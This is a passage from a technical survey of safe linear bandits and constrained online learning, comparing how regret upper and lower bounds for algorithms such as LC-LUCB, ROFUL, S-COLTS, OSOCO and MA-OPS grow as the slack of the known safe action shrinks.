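This formula contains the true length of θ, whereas a fixed bonus depends on an assumed upper bound on rewards. ROFUL's bound is therefore better when the assumed bound is loose and the limit is not very strict. In the one-number example with s = 0.1, the factor in front is 40 and the bound is about 1.09 million, which is worse than the trivial bound. But ROFUL and LC-LUCB play almost the same actions in one dimension, so the difference between their bounds of 1.09 million and 563,000 comes from the proofs, not the learners.

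Hutchinson and colleagues also separate the regret from learning which direction is best from the regret from learning how far it is safe to go in that direction. Suppose the best action beats every safe action in any other direction by a fixed margin, and the learner knows that margin. The learner can then identify the best direction in a number of rounds that grows only as a power of log T. After that, the problem is one-dimensional, and the leading term of the regret is of order √T/s. This term doesn't depend on the dimension, but it still depends on the slack because the learner doesn't know exactly where the safety limit is.

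Another of their algorithms, Safe-PE, works on action sets made up of finitely many line segments from the origin and gradually eliminates the bad directions. Its regret is of order √(dT)/s², provided the number of directions is not exponential in d. This grows more slowly with the dimension than ROFUL's regret, but faster as the slack s shrinks. ROFUL still had lower regret in a simulation with ten directions in ten dimensions.

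### Perturbing the constraint as well

S-COLTS, one of the algorithms in Gangrade and Saligrama's *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, adds noise to the estimates of both the reward and the constraints. It finds the best action for the perturbed problem, which may be unsafe, and then mixes it with the known safe action until the result is in the pessimistic set. The perturbed problem has linear constraints. In most earlier methods, the constraints contain the square root from the confidence set, and Gangrade and Saligrama write that this square root often makes the optimization about ten times slower.

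The noise has to keep x⋆ feasible in the perturbed problem reasonably often. If each constraint had independent noise, every additional constraint would be another chance to exclude x⋆. S-COLTS therefore draws one random vector, adds it to the reward estimate, and subtracts it from the estimate of each constraint. A draw that raises the estimated reward of x⋆ then also lowers its estimated value in every constraint.

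With high probability, S-COLTS never breaks a constraint, and its regret is of order

(1 + g/s) d^(3/2)√T + (g/s²) d²,

up to logarithmic factors. This bound contains the true reward gap g, although the learner doesn't know it. In the one-number example with μ = 1, its slack factor is 2 however small s is.

Gangrade and Saligrama observe that the factor 1 + g/s appears in all known regret bounds for per-round safety in linear bandits, and they attribute it to the requirement of always being safe. These are upper bounds, however. In the lower bound that Zuo and Stradi prove for policies, the slack of the known policy appears only in a term that doesn't grow with T.

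The table compares the four main algorithms. The slack factors multiply the regret orders, and all entries leave out logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | Action set | Known safe action | Regret order | Slack factor | Computation per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC-LUCB | star-convex around the safe action; may change between rounds | any, with known cost and reward | d√T | 1 + 2(1 − r₀)/s | intractable in general, easy for finitely many segments |
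| Safe-LTS | convex and fixed | the origin | d^(3/2)√T | 1 + 2LS/s | one convex problem with conic constraints |
| ROFUL | star-convex around the origin | the origin | d√T | 2(‖θ‖ + S)/s | intractable in general, easy for finitely many segments |
| S-COLTS | convex | any; cost and reward may be unknown | d^(3/2)√T | 1 + g/s | one problem with linear constraints, then a line search |

*Safety by Design* (2026) requires the actual cost, including noise, to stay below the limit with high probability. Its safe action is zero, and its regret bound is again √T times a factor of the form 1 + constant/τ. *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2026) uses the same mixture of a candidate action and the safe action, for a learner that can make quantum queries.

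### Simulations with different slacks

Pacchiano and colleagues tested LC-LUCB with cost limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The safe action was the origin, so the slack equaled the limit in each case. The action set consisted of ten line segments in ten dimensions. They built these by scaling the vector (0, 1, …, 9) to length 1 and cyclically shifting its entries. The reward vector was the unshifted scaled vector, and the cost vector had the same entries in reverse order.

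Averaged over ten runs, regret was highest at the smallest limit. The order of the results agrees with the theory, since the theorem's factor α_r falls from 11 at a limit of 0.2 to 5 at 0.5 and 3.5 at 0.8. LC-LUCB satisfied the constraint and had lower regret than Safe-LTS at all three limits.

They are not a good test of the 1/s rate, though. The best action without any constraint is the unshifted vector, whose expected cost is 120/285, or about 0.42, so the constraint excludes it only when the limit is 0.2. At 0.5 and 0.8, the best action costs less than the limit, and the learner can eventually play it in full. The reward gap also falls from 1 at the two larger limits to about 0.48 at 0.2, so the ratio of reward gap to slack rises only from 1.25 at a limit of 0.8 to about 2.4 at 0.2.

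Hutchinson and colleagues compared ROFUL with a fixed-bonus algorithm similar to LC-LUCB on random problems, with 30 trials for each range of slacks. When the slack was between 0.25 and 1, ROFUL had lower regret on average. When it was between 0.05 and 0.25, the averages were similar, but ROFUL's results varied more from trial to trial.

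## How does slack enter when the losses are chosen by an adversary?

Bandit algorithms such as LC-LUCB can learn the reward vector because it is fixed. When an adversary chooses the losses, the learner can't predict the next loss from past ones, but it sees each loss function in full after acting, so it only has to explore the constraint. The regret bound that Hutchinson and colleagues prove for this problem again has a factor of one over the slack, but the numerator is now a bound on how much the loss can differ between any two actions, rather than the reward gap.

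### OSOCO

Their algorithm, OSOCO (optimistically safe online convex optimization), runs a standard online algorithm that looks for low losses, and shrinks its choices towards the known safe action at the origin until they are safe. OSOCO works in phases:

1. At the start of a phase, it estimates the constraint by least squares and computes the optimistic and pessimistic sets. It keeps both sets until the phase ends.
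2. In each round, the online algorithm proposes an action zₜ from the optimistic set.
3. OSOCO finds the largest γₜ between 0 and 1 for which γₜzₜ is in the pessimistic set, and plays xₜ = γₜzₜ.
4. It observes the loss function and the noisy constraint values. The online algorithm then updates as if it had played zₜ itself, which is possible because the loss function gives the loss of every action.
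5. When the determinant of the matrix V is more than twice what it was at the start of the phase, OSOCO begins a new phase and restarts the online algorithm.

In the one-number example with s = 0.1 and μ between 0.05 and 0.4, a proposal of 1 becomes 0.25. In higher dimensions, OSOCO shrinks the proposal instead of moving it to the nearest point in the pessimistic set because shrinking keeps its direction. The learner then gathers evidence about the constraint in the direction the online algorithm proposed.

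The phases are needed because standard online algorithms have guarantees only for a fixed action set. The determinant can double only about d log T times, and Hutchinson and colleagues prove that there are at most 4d log T phases. In two dimensions, that is at most 74 phases in 10,000 rounds. If the online algorithm has regret of at most C√τ over τ rounds, restarting it in each of N phases gives a total regret of at most C√(NT).

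The online algorithm must also work on an optimistic set that may not be convex. One option is Hedge, which keeps a weight for each of finitely many actions, lowers the weights of actions with high losses, and picks an action at random according to the weights. With a fine enough grid of actions, C is of order √d, up to logarithmic factors. The grid is impractical except in very low dimensions. With D = 2 and G = 1 (defined below), the formula in the proof allows for nearly 600 trillion points in five dimensions over 10,000 rounds.

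A version that needs less computation slightly enlarges the optimistic set so that it becomes a union of 2d convex sets. The algorithm runs gradient descent in each set and uses Hedge to choose among the 2d results. The larger set contains proposals that are further from being safe, so the regret rises from order d√T to order d^(3/2)√T.

### The regret bound

Suppose no action is longer than D/2, so that no two actions are more than D apart, and no loss function has a gradient longer than G. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every action that OSOCO plays is safe, and for T ≥ 3 its regret is at most

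(4DG/s) β_T √(3dT log T) + C√(4dT log T) + 2DG√(2T log(1/δ)).

The confidence radius β_T is the same as in the bandit problem, except that λ is max(1, D²) and δ is divided by the number of constraints.

The proof splits the regret into two sums. The cost of safety, the sum of fₜ(xₜ) − fₜ(zₜ), is the extra loss from playing the shrunken action xₜ instead of the proposal zₜ. The optimistic regret, the sum of fₜ(zₜ) − fₜ(x⋆), is the regret the learner would have if it could play every proposal.

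The optimistic regret accounts for the last two terms of the bound and doesn't depend on the slack. With high probability, every optimistic set contains all the safe actions, including x⋆, so the online algorithm competes with x⋆ in every phase, no matter how little of each proposal the learner can safely play.

The slack enters through the cost of safety. Let w be the confidence width at the proposal zₜ. By the same argument as for bandits, the learner can keep at least a fraction s/(s + 2w) of the proposal. Rearranging this gives

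1 − γₜ ≤ 2γₜw/s.

Here γₜw is the width at the action that the learner actually plays. Shrinking the proposal raises the loss by at most DG(1 − γₜ), so the extra loss in a round is at most 2DG/s times the width at the played action. The elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of these widths. Within a phase the estimates are out of date, but the determinant rule ensures that this at most doubles the widths, which turns the 2 into a 4. (Since no action is longer than D/2, the proof could use D/2 in place of D here and halve the term.)

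For the one-number example with s = 0.1, D = 2, G = 1, δ = 0.05 and a million rounds, the cost-of-safety term is about 3.1 million, while the trivial bound is 1 million. The term drops below the trivial bound only after about 13 million rounds, compared with 270,000 for LC-LUCB's bound. Most of the difference comes from the factor 4DG/s, which is 80 here, while LC-LUCB's factor is 21.

### Why a good safe action doesn't help

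A learner in a bandit loses little by staying close to a nearly optimal safe action. When an adversary chooses the losses, the safe action can be much worse than the proposed action in some rounds, even if its total loss is as low as any other action's.

Suppose μ = s in the one-number example, so that every action is safe. The loss is −x for the first m rounds and +x in all later rounds, and there are more than 2m rounds. The best fixed action is then 0, which is also the known safe action, so the gap between them is zero. The online algorithm sees only past losses, so it raises its proposals during the first m rounds and lowers them afterwards. The learner plays only a small fraction of each early proposal, which would have reduced its loss, and a larger fraction of each later one, which increases it. Its regret can therefore be positive even though it started at the best action.

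The factor DG is still larger than necessary. Because the losses are convex, shrinking a proposal raises the loss by at most (1 − γₜ)(fₜ(0) − fₜ(zₜ)). The proof could therefore replace DG with the largest amount by which the safe action's loss exceeds the proposal's in any round. This would lower the bound when the safe action is nearly the best available in every round, but not when it is good only on average.

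### Simulations

Hutchinson and colleagues compared OSOCO with SO-PGD and drift-plus-penalty (DPP) in a two-dimensional problem, with 30 trials for each algorithm. DPP lets the learner violate the constraint and penalizes violations more heavily as they accumulate. The loss was 3‖x − vₜ‖², with vₜ drawn from the square [−1, 0]², and the constraint was −x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.8.

With its standard settings, DPP had the lowest regret but violated the constraint by a sizable amount. With settings that kept the violations very small, its regret became substantial. OSOCO had the next lowest regret after standard DPP, ahead of SO-PGD, and never violated the fixed constraint.

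The slack was 0.8 in every trial, so the results don't show how regret changes with the slack. They also provide little evidence about the effect of noise, because the noise level was only 0.01 and accounts for about 2% of OSOCO's confidence radius. Nearly all of the rest comes from the assumed bound on the constraint's coefficients.

The problem shows how loose the factor DG can be. DG is about 29 here, but the known safe action is at most 6 worse than any other action in each round. If the vₜ are uniformly distributed, the known safe action is on average 1.44 worse than the best safe action.

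### Loss given up per unit of information

Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, give a more general account that also covers nonlinear constraints. The learner knows a class of functions that contains the true constraint, and sees noisy measurements of its value at the actions played. It keeps the functions that fit the data so far and uses them to define the optimistic and pessimistic sets. As in OSOCO, an online algorithm proposes actions from the optimistic set. A map M then turns each proposal, or each probability distribution over proposals, into something the learner can play safely. Shrinking towards the origin is one such map.

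The width of an action is the largest disagreement about its constraint value between any two of the remaining functions. It measures how much the learner can still find out by playing that action. Sridharan and Yoo define κ* as the largest possible value of the ratio

(expected loss of the safe play − expected loss of the proposal) / expected width of the safe play.

If κ* is small, the learner either loses little by being cautious or learns a lot in return. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, the learner is safe in every round and its regret is at most

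κ* · min over α of (αT + 20PE(α)/α) + B + √(T log(1/δ)).

B is the regret of the online algorithm on the optimistic sets, and P bounds the total squared error of the learner's predictions of the constraint. E(α) is the eluder dimension. It is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which a learner who knows the constraint values of the earlier actions to within about α still can't reliably predict the value of the next one.

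The expression in parentheses bounds the sum of the widths, as the elliptical potential lemma does. Rounds with a width below α contribute at most αT in total, and the eluder dimension limits the number of rounds with larger widths. For linear constraints, P and E(α) are both of order d, up to logarithmic factors. Choosing α of order d/√T then makes the expression of order d√T.

It remains to find κ* for the shrinking map. Suppose the constraint vector is no longer than 1, the limit is s, no action is longer than D_a, and moving a distance r changes the loss by at most D_ℓ r. Let w now be the full width of the proposal, from the lowest plausible constraint value to the highest. The learner can keep a fraction γ of at least s/(s + w), so (1 − γ)/γ is at most w/s. It gives up at most D_ℓD_a(1 − γ) in loss, and the width of the action it plays is γw. Therefore

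κ* ≤ D_ℓD_a(1 − γ)/(γw) ≤ D_ℓD_a/s.

The width cancels, as it did in the choice of LC-LUCB's bonus. When the losses are also linear, the regret is of order (d/s)√T, up to logarithmic factors.

Sridharan and Yoo's online algorithm for linear losses doesn't need phases. It runs gradient descent on the convex hull of the current optimistic set, which may change every round. It writes the resulting point as a weighted average of at most d + 1 actions from the optimistic set and proposes one of them at random, using the weights as probabilities. Because the losses are linear, the expected loss of the proposal equals the loss of the average. With curved losses it could be higher, so this method doesn't extend to the general convex losses that OSOCO handles.

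With m constraints that share the same limit, κ* stays the same, but their regret bound grows in proportion to m. OSOCO's bound grows more slowly with m, which affects it only through the logarithm in the confidence radius.

If the learner may break the limit, it can play the proposals directly, so it gives up nothing for safety and κ* drops out of the regret bound. The violation in each round is at most the width of the proposal, so the cumulative violation is also of order d√T for linear constraints. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (Yu, Lee and Lee, 2026) similarly proves that, for random convex constraints, expected regret is of order √T and expected cumulative violation is of order √T log T, even if no action has any slack.

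### Constraints on a curved scale

Sometimes the learner observes the constraint on a different scale. In Sridharan and Yoo's generalized linear case, the constraint is σ(μ·x − s) ≤ 0, where σ is a known increasing function with σ(0) = 0. If the slope of σ lies between c₁ and c₂, the shrinking map gives

κ* ≤ (c₂/c₁) · D_ℓD_a/(c₁s).

When σ is a straight line, the first factor is 1 and c₁s is the slack on the observed scale. If σ is flatter in some places than in others, the learner may have to take most of its readings where the observed value barely changes. With slopes between 0.5 and 1, the bound is four times as large as with a slope of 1 everywhere.

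### Unrelated actions

A learner with a finite list of unrelated actions cannot shrink them, so Sridharan and Yoo replace the slack with a separation Δ₀ in this case. They assume that for any two candidate constraint functions, the initial safe set contains an action on which they differ by at least Δ₀. The learner plays the safe action on which the remaining candidates disagree most until only one candidate is left, and then follows the online algorithm. The paper's formula maximizes this disagreement over all actions, but safety requires the learner to choose from the safe ones. The learner loses at most 1 in any round, and every exploratory round has a width of at least Δ₀, so κ* is at most 1/Δ₀.

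For example, suppose there is one safe action and one uncertain action. The safe action is 0.2 below the limit if the uncertain action is safe, and 0.3 below if the uncertain action is unsafe. These margins differ by 0.1, so with unit noise the learner needs on the order of 100 readings of the safe action to tell whether the uncertain action is safe. It would need just as many if the margins were 20 and 20.1. If the margin were the same in both cases, readings of the safe action would carry no information about the uncertain action, however much slack there was.

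Exploration also stops permanently once one candidate is left. There are at most about 20PE/Δ₀² exploratory rounds, and this limit doesn't grow with T for a finite class of candidates. The general bound of κ* times √T is therefore loose in this case.

### Exact feedback and strongly convex constraints

The factor of one over the slack can disappear if the learner has better information. Hutchinson and Alizadeh (2024), in *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Multi-Point Feedback*, let the learner play d + 1 actions in each round and see the exact loss and constraint value at each. The constraint function g has to be smooth and strongly convex, which means that its curvature lies between two known positive numbers M and L. The regret is at most

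2DG√(d(d/4 + L/M − 1)T) + 1,

with no slack in it.

From the d + 1 values, the learner estimates the gradient of g at its current action x. Suppose the online algorithm proposes moving by a vector v. Ignoring the small error in the gradient, the proposal is in the optimistic set if

g(x) + ∇g(x)·v + (M/2)‖v‖² ≤ 0,

and in the pessimistic set if the same holds with L in place of M. If the learner moves only by (M/L)v, the left-hand side of the pessimistic condition is at most (1 − M/L)g(x), which is not positive because x is safe. The learner can therefore always cover at least a fraction M/L of the distance to the proposal, even if x is almost on the limit. For a noisy linear constraint, the fraction that the learner can be sure of covering is s/(s + 2w), which goes to zero with the slack.

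The slack of the starting action still limits how far apart the d + 1 actions can be. This does no harm when the readings are exact, because closer points give a better estimate of the gradient. If the readings had noise of standard deviation σ, points a distance h apart would give an error of order σ/h in that estimate, so less slack would mean a larger error.

Strong convexity also rules out problems in which every action has little slack but the optimum is far away, because if the largest slack is ρ, all safe actions lie within √(2ρ/M) of the action with the most slack.

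### Constraints that change slowly

In *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025) let the constraint change by at most ε from one round to the next. They compare the learner with the best safe action in each round instead of a single fixed action. The known safe action may have zero slack, but the learner doesn't get stuck, because after each round it sees the whole constraint function without noise, whatever it played.

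To stay safe, the learner can solve the previous round's problem with the limit tightened by ε. This raises the best achievable loss by at most ε times the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, which is the rate at which the best loss changes as the limit moves. Hamoud and colleagues assume that some action has slack of at least ρ in every round and show that the multiplier is then at most L_fR/ρ, where L_fR bounds the difference in loss between any two actions. This ratio has the same form as OSOCO's, but with the largest slack in place of the starting action's.

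Solving the full problem in every round takes a lot of computation, so their main algorithm instead adjusts the multiplier by one gradient step per round. For strongly convex losses, its regret is of order √((V_f + V_g)T), where V_f and V_g measure how much the losses and constraints change in total. This bound omits factors that depend on the slack ρ. Substituting their constants into the proof gives a term that grows as ρ^(−7.5) when the constraint is curved, so the guarantee is very weak for small ρ, although the algorithm may do much better than the guarantee.

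### Seeing only the loss of the chosen action

When the learner sees only the loss of the action it plays, it has to explore the losses as well as the constraint, and a small slack restricts both kinds of exploration. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) studies this case for a finite set of actions. If violations may accumulate, the regret bound replaces √T with the square root of the best safe strategy's total loss, which is smaller than √T when that strategy loses little. When every round must be safe, the paper's algorithm SOLB has a regret bound with two terms that depend on the data.

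In the policy problem of Zuo and Stradi, a learner whose known safe policy has a small margin d may have to play that policy for many episodes, even if the adversary assigns it very high losses. The regret of their algorithm, MA-OPS (margin-adaptive optimistic policy search), has the best possible joint dependence on d and the largest slack ρ, and the algorithm does not need ρ as an input.

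## Is the growth of regret with shrinking slack unavoidable?

The upper bounds on regret in the previous two sections grow as the slack shrinks, but a better algorithm or a tighter proof might remove this growth. Ruling that out requires a lower bound, which shows that every algorithm has at least a certain amount of regret on some problem.

When every round must be safe, regret of order √T/s is unavoidable on some problems. In these problems, the best action lies exactly on the safety limit, and no action has more slack than the known safe action. If some other action has much more slack, the learner may lose only a limited number of rounds by starting from an action with little slack.

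### A slack term that does not grow with T

For slack s and a known safe action with reward r₀, Pacchiano and colleagues prove that every algorithm has regret of at least

max( d√T/(8e²), (1 − r₀)/(21s²) )

on some problem, if T is large enough. The first term is a standard lower bound for linear bandits and has nothing to do with safety. The second term requires T to be at least 8e/s², or about 22/s².

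The second term comes from two versions of a problem with at least four arms. The learner chooses a probability for each arm, and its choice is safe if the average cost is at most τ. With r₀ = 0.3, the first four arms are:

| Arm | Reward | Cost if arm 3 is unsafe | Cost if arm 3 is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (known to be safe) | 0.3 | τ − s | τ − s |
| 1 | 1.0 | τ + 2s | τ + 2s |
| 2 | 0.2 | τ − s | τ − s |
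| 3 | 0.6 | τ + 2s | τ − s |

If arm 3 is unsafe, the best choice is to play arm 0 with probability 2/3 and arm 1 with probability 1/3, which earns about 0.53. A learner that gives arm 0 less than half of the total probability has to make up the missing slack with arm 2, and loses at least 0.017 per round on average. If arm 3 is safe, the best choice is to play arm 3 with probability 2/3 and arm 1 with probability 1/3, which earns about 0.73. A learner that gives arm 0 half of the total probability or more then loses at least 0.15 per round.

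To have low regret in both versions, the learner must therefore rely on arm 0 when arm 3 is unsafe and move away from arm 0 when arm 3 is safe. It can tell the versions apart only by playing arm 3. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how well data can distinguish two hypotheses. With unit Gaussian noise, each play of arm 3 adds half the squared difference between its two possible mean costs to this divergence. Those costs differ by 3s, so each play adds 9s²/2.

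The total divergence must be at least 1/2, so the learner has to play arm 3 at least 1/(9s²) times on average, even when arm 3 is unsafe. In that case, arm 1 has the same cost as arm 3 and earns 0.4 more per play, so the learner loses at least 0.4/(9s²) in total reward on average by playing arm 3.

For general r₀, this argument gives 4(1 − r₀)/(63s²), which is slightly more than the theorem states. The printed proof contains two mistakes that don't affect the result. It takes arm 3 alone as the best choice when arm 3 is safe, and it uses a divergence of 2s² per play instead of 9s²/2. With the correct optimum, the loss of 0.15 per round stays the same. The correct divergence gives fewer plays, but the printed proof also underestimates the loss per play, and correcting that more than offsets the reduction. The printed construction also needs r₀ to be at least 1/8, since otherwise the reward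 of arm 2 would be negative.

This theorem gives a much weaker dependence on slack than the upper bounds do. Its slack term exceeds its √T term only when the slack s is below about 1.7√((1 − r₀)/d) T^(−1/4). With four arms, r₀ = 0.3 and a million rounds, this threshold is 0.022. At a slack of 0.1, the lower bound is 68, the same as without a safety constraint. LC-LUCB's upper bound at that slack is 15 times as large as it would be without the constraint.

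Ignoring constants, the gap between the upper and lower bounds is widest when s is about T^(−1/4). The upper bound is then of order T^(3/4) and the lower bound of order √T, a difference of a factor of about 32 over a million rounds. Gangrade and Saligrama cite Pacchiano and colleagues for the claim that regret bounds must grow with 1/s. The theorem supports this for very small slacks, but it doesn't show that 1/s has to multiply √T.

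The slack term doesn't grow with T because the two possible costs of arm 3 differ by a fixed amount. After roughly 1/s² readings, the learner knows which version it faces. A lower bound of order √T/s requires this difference to shrink as T grows, so that the learner remains unsure until the end.

### Two values of μ that the learner can't tell apart

The one-number example, in which action x has reward x and cost μx, makes this possible. Suppose μ is either s or s + 1/√T. The calculation below covers only this example and is not a published theorem, though proofs for randomized learners use the same idea.

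1. The expected costs of action x under the two values differ by x/√T, which is at most 1/√T. Each reading therefore adds at most 1/(2T) to the divergence, and T readings add at most 1/2. The rewards are the same in both cases, so they carry no information about μ.
2. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs between the two cases by at most the square root of half the divergence, which is 1/2.
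3. If μ = s + 1/√T, only actions up to s/(s + 1/√T) are safe. A learner that guarantees safety with probability 1 − δ stays in this range in every round with at least that probability. If μ = s, it must then stay in the same range with probability at least 1/2 − δ.
4. If μ = s, however, action 1 is safe and earns 1. A learner that stays in the smaller range loses at least (1/√T)/(s + 1/√T) in each round.

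With probability at least 1/2 − δ, the regret when μ = s is thus at least

√T / (s + 1/√T).

Regret is never negative when μ = s, so the expected regret is at least (1/2 − δ) times this amount. For a million rounds and δ = 0.05, this lower bound is about 4,500 when the slack is 0.1, 8,800 when it is 0.05, and 41,000 when it is 0.01. Without the constraint, the learner would play 1 in every round and have no regret.

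LC-LUCB's regret in the same example is roughly 120,000 for a slack of 0.1. Most of this comes from keeping the expected cost in round t about β_T/√t below the limit, where β_T is about 5. Over T rounds, this margin adds about 2β_T√T/s, or 102,000, to the regret. The lower bound also grows as √T/s, so a better algorithm could reduce the constant, and perhaps the logarithmic factor in β_T, but not the 1/s.

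The argument also shows how the reward gap and the noise enter. If action x earns r₀ + gx and the noise has standard deviation σ, the two values of μ can differ by σ/√T, and the expected regret is at least

(1/2 − δ) gσ√T / (s + σ/√T).

For slacks well above σ/√T, this is proportional to the reward gap divided by the slack, as in the upper bounds.

When s is at most σ/√T, the bound is at least (1/2 − δ)gT/2. With δ = 0.05, the learner then loses on average at least 22% of the reward gap per round, whatever algorithm it uses. For a million rounds with unit noise, this applies when the slack is 0.001 or less. Even the average of a million readings is typically off by 0.001, so the learner can't rule out costs that would make action 1 unsafe by an amount comparable to its slack.

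The threshold of 1/√T is nearly tight, because LC-LUCB's upper bound improves on the trivial bound once T is of order 1/s², up to logarithmic factors. The slack therefore sets a minimum length for any useful run, and halving the slack quadruples that minimum.

### Published bounds of the same form

Several papers prove regret lower bounds of order √T/ρ, where ρ is the largest slack, for learners that choose at random among actions and need to be safe only on average. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) gives an early bound of this kind for losses chosen by an adversary. It applies to any algorithm whose cumulative violation grows more slowly than √T, so allowing violations that small doesn't remove the 1/ρ factor.

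The one-number example shows why √T is the relevant amount of violation. A learner that always plays action 1 has no regret if μ = s. If μ = s + 1/√T, the same learner exceeds the limit by 1/√T in every round, or by √T in total.

Zuo and Stradi prove their √T/ρ bound using an action whose loss is low and whose cost is either exactly at the limit or about 1/√T above it. In the second case, the learner must sometimes play an action with slack to offset the excess. If that action has slack ρ and the excess is ε, its probability must be at least ε/(ρ + ε), the same fraction as in step 4 with ρ in place of s. The learner can't tell which case it faces, so this caution adds regret even when the low-loss action is safe.

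*Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* adds the gap between the safe strategy and the best one. Its lower bound is of order

(Δ/ρ)√T + √(ωT).

Δ bounds the root-mean-square difference in loss between the known safe strategy and the best safe one, and ω describes how much the best strategy loses per round. The paper assumes that the known strategy has the largest slack, so ρ is also that strategy's slack.

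The upper bound for the paper's algorithm SOLB matches the dependence on Δ/ρ but has an extra factor of 1/ρ in front of √(ωT). The paper conjectures that this extra factor is unnecessary. For K actions, the proof also produces a term of order K/ρ⁶ that grows with T only through a logarithm. The final theorem omits this term, although it could be large in practice if ρ is small.

### When caution stops costing reward

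In all the problems used to derive the √T/s and √T/ρ bounds, the best action is at the safety limit, so caution adds a little regret in every round.

If μ is s/2 in the one-number example, action 1 reaches only half the limit. The learner can play it in every round once its error at that action is below s/2. If one standard error is enough, that takes about 4/s² informative readings, or 400 for a slack of 0.1. After that, the constraint adds no regret. When the optimum has slack, the exploration phase of Safe-LUCB, the algorithm of Amani and colleagues, also adds regret only once.

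A constraint on a running total can also become easier to satisfy over time. In conservative bandits, the learner's total reward so far must stay above a fixed fraction of what a baseline would have earned. If the learner may fall 10% short, each round it plays the baseline adds 10% of the baseline's reward to the amount it can risk later. A learner with very little room at first can therefore play the baseline until it has enough room to experiment, which per-round safety doesn't permit.

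A stricter rule lets the learner fall behind the baseline by only a logarithmic amount in total, so the allowed shortfall barely grows over time. Under that rule, safety does multiply the unavoidable √T regret in adversarial bandits by a lasting factor. *Prudent-Banker* (2026) extends this result to learners that receive their feedback late. The factor doesn't measure distance from a cost limit, so it doesn't give a bound in terms of slack.

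### A poor start when better actions exist

Neither the four-arm problem nor the one-number example contains an action with more slack than the known safe one. In the four-arm problem every safe arm has slack s, and in the one-number example action 0 has the most slack. These lower bounds therefore can't show whether regret grows because the starting action is badly placed or because every action is close to the limit.

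Zuo and Stradi do separate the two effects, for learners that have to be safe on average. With s for the slack of the known policy and ρ for the largest slack, they prove that regret must be of order

√T/ρ + 1/(sρ).

This holds with probability at least 3/4 − 2δ on some problem with three actions, if ρ is at most 1/8 and T is at least 1/(sρ). Only the largest slack multiplies √T.

The argument for the second term, which contains the starting action's slack s, uses two actions with low losses. One is safe with slack ρ and the other is unsafe, but the learner doesn't know which is which. The known safe starting action has a high loss.

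Suppose the unsafe action is 3ρ over the limit. A choice that is safe in both cases can then give the two low-loss actions a total probability of at most s/(s + ρ), or about s/ρ when s is small. Each play of one of them adds about ρ² to the divergence, so an average round adds about sρ, and the learner needs on the order of 1/(sρ) rounds to find out which of the two is safe. Until then, it must mostly play the known action, which has high loss.

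With s = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, this takes about 1,000 rounds, ignoring constants. The √T/ρ term reaches the same size after 10,000 rounds and is larger from then on. In general, the start's term is larger only while s is below 1/√T, and even then regret need not be linear in T. For a million rounds and ρ = 0.1, the start's term reaches the order of T only when s falls to about 0.00001, a hundredth of 1/√T.

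### Searching for a better starting point

Zuo and Stradi's algorithm MA-OPS matches this lower bound up to logarithmic factors and factors for the size of the problem. It starts by looking for a policy with more slack:

1. It computes an optimistic estimate of the largest slack and the policy that would attain it.
2. It computes a pessimistic estimate of that policy's slack.
3. If the pessimistic estimate, or the slack of the known policy, is at least half the optimistic estimate, the search ends. The policy it has found then has at least half the largest slack.
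4. Otherwise, it tries the new policy with as high a probability as it can certify as safe, and uses the known policy the rest of the time.

The search involves about 1/ρ² trials of new policies, and most of its time can go into waiting between them. If every trial required a wait of 1/s episodes, the search would take about 1/(sρ²) episodes, or 10,000 in the example with s = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1.

But the wait depends on how far over the limit the new policy might be, which becomes less uncertain as the learner gathers data. Over n trials, the uncertainties add up to only about √n, so the total wait is about √n/s. With n = 1/ρ², the total is 1/(sρ) episodes, or 1,000.

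After the search, MA-OPS uses the policy it has found as its new known safe policy and runs S-OPS, an algorithm whose regret is of order √T divided by the slack of its starting policy. In this example, running S-OPS from the original policy for a million episodes would give a bound of about 100,000. Searching first lowers the bound to about 11,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Small steps and rare large steps

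A learner that must keep every action safe can't gather information as quickly. A small example, which is again a derivation and not a published result, shows why.

Let an action be a pair of nonnegative numbers (a, b) whose sum is at most 1, such as the doses of two drugs. The reward is a + b and the limit on expected cost is s. One drug lowers the cost by 1/2 per unit and the other raises it by 3/2, but the learner doesn't know which is which. The known safe action is (0, 0), with slack s. One unit of the drug that lowers the cost would earn the maximum reward and have slack s + 1/2.

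An action is certain to be safe only if it meets the limit in both cases. Adding the two conditions gives a + b ≤ 2s, so the learner's reward is at most 2s per round until it knows more. For these actions, the expected costs in the two cases differ by at most 4s/3, so each round adds at most 8s²/9 to the divergence.

By the same reasoning as in the one-number example, the learner is still in this set after 9/(16s²) rounds with probability at least 1/2 − 2δ. The term is 2δ because leaving the set breaks the limit in one of the two cases, and the learner is allowed to break the limit with probability δ in each. With s = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the learner loses about 5,500 in the first 5,625 rounds with probability at least 0.4, even though an excellent action with plenty of slack is available.

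If the learner only had to be safe on average, it could give a full dose of each drug with probability s and no dose otherwise. The expected cost would be exactly s in both cases. Each full dose adds 2 to the divergence, so an average round adds 4s, which is at least 450 times as much as with small safe doses when s = 0.01. The average dose is the same 2s, but the information from a dose grows with its square, so a few large doses give far more information than many small ones. This is why the regret from a poor start is of order 1/(sρ) when safety is required only in expectation, but can be of order 1/s² when it is required in every round.

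### What determines regret after the start

In d dimensions, a learner that must be safe in every round may have to explore d directions, which suggests that it needs about d/s² rounds to move away from a starting action with small slack s. After that, it knows other safe actions and no longer depends on the slack of the first one. The total regret would then be about d/s² plus a √T term that depends on the actions with the most slack.

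This argument is only heuristic. The two-drug example shows that the wait can be as long as 1/s² rounds, but it doesn't show that some algorithm can always end the wait within d/s² rounds. In the known bounds for LC-LUCB, ROFUL and S-COLTS, √T is still multiplied by a factor that depends on the starting slack.

The heuristic is plausible because a learner can stay below the limit in several ways. Suppose the best action x⋆ is on the limit. To stay w below the limit, the learner can mix x⋆ with any strictly safe action a, giving a the weight w/Γ(a), where Γ(a) is the slack of a. This reduces the reward by wΔ(a)/Γ(a), where Δ(a) is the reward gap between x⋆ and a. The learner should therefore use the action with the smallest ratio Δ(a)/Γ(a), which need not be the known safe action.

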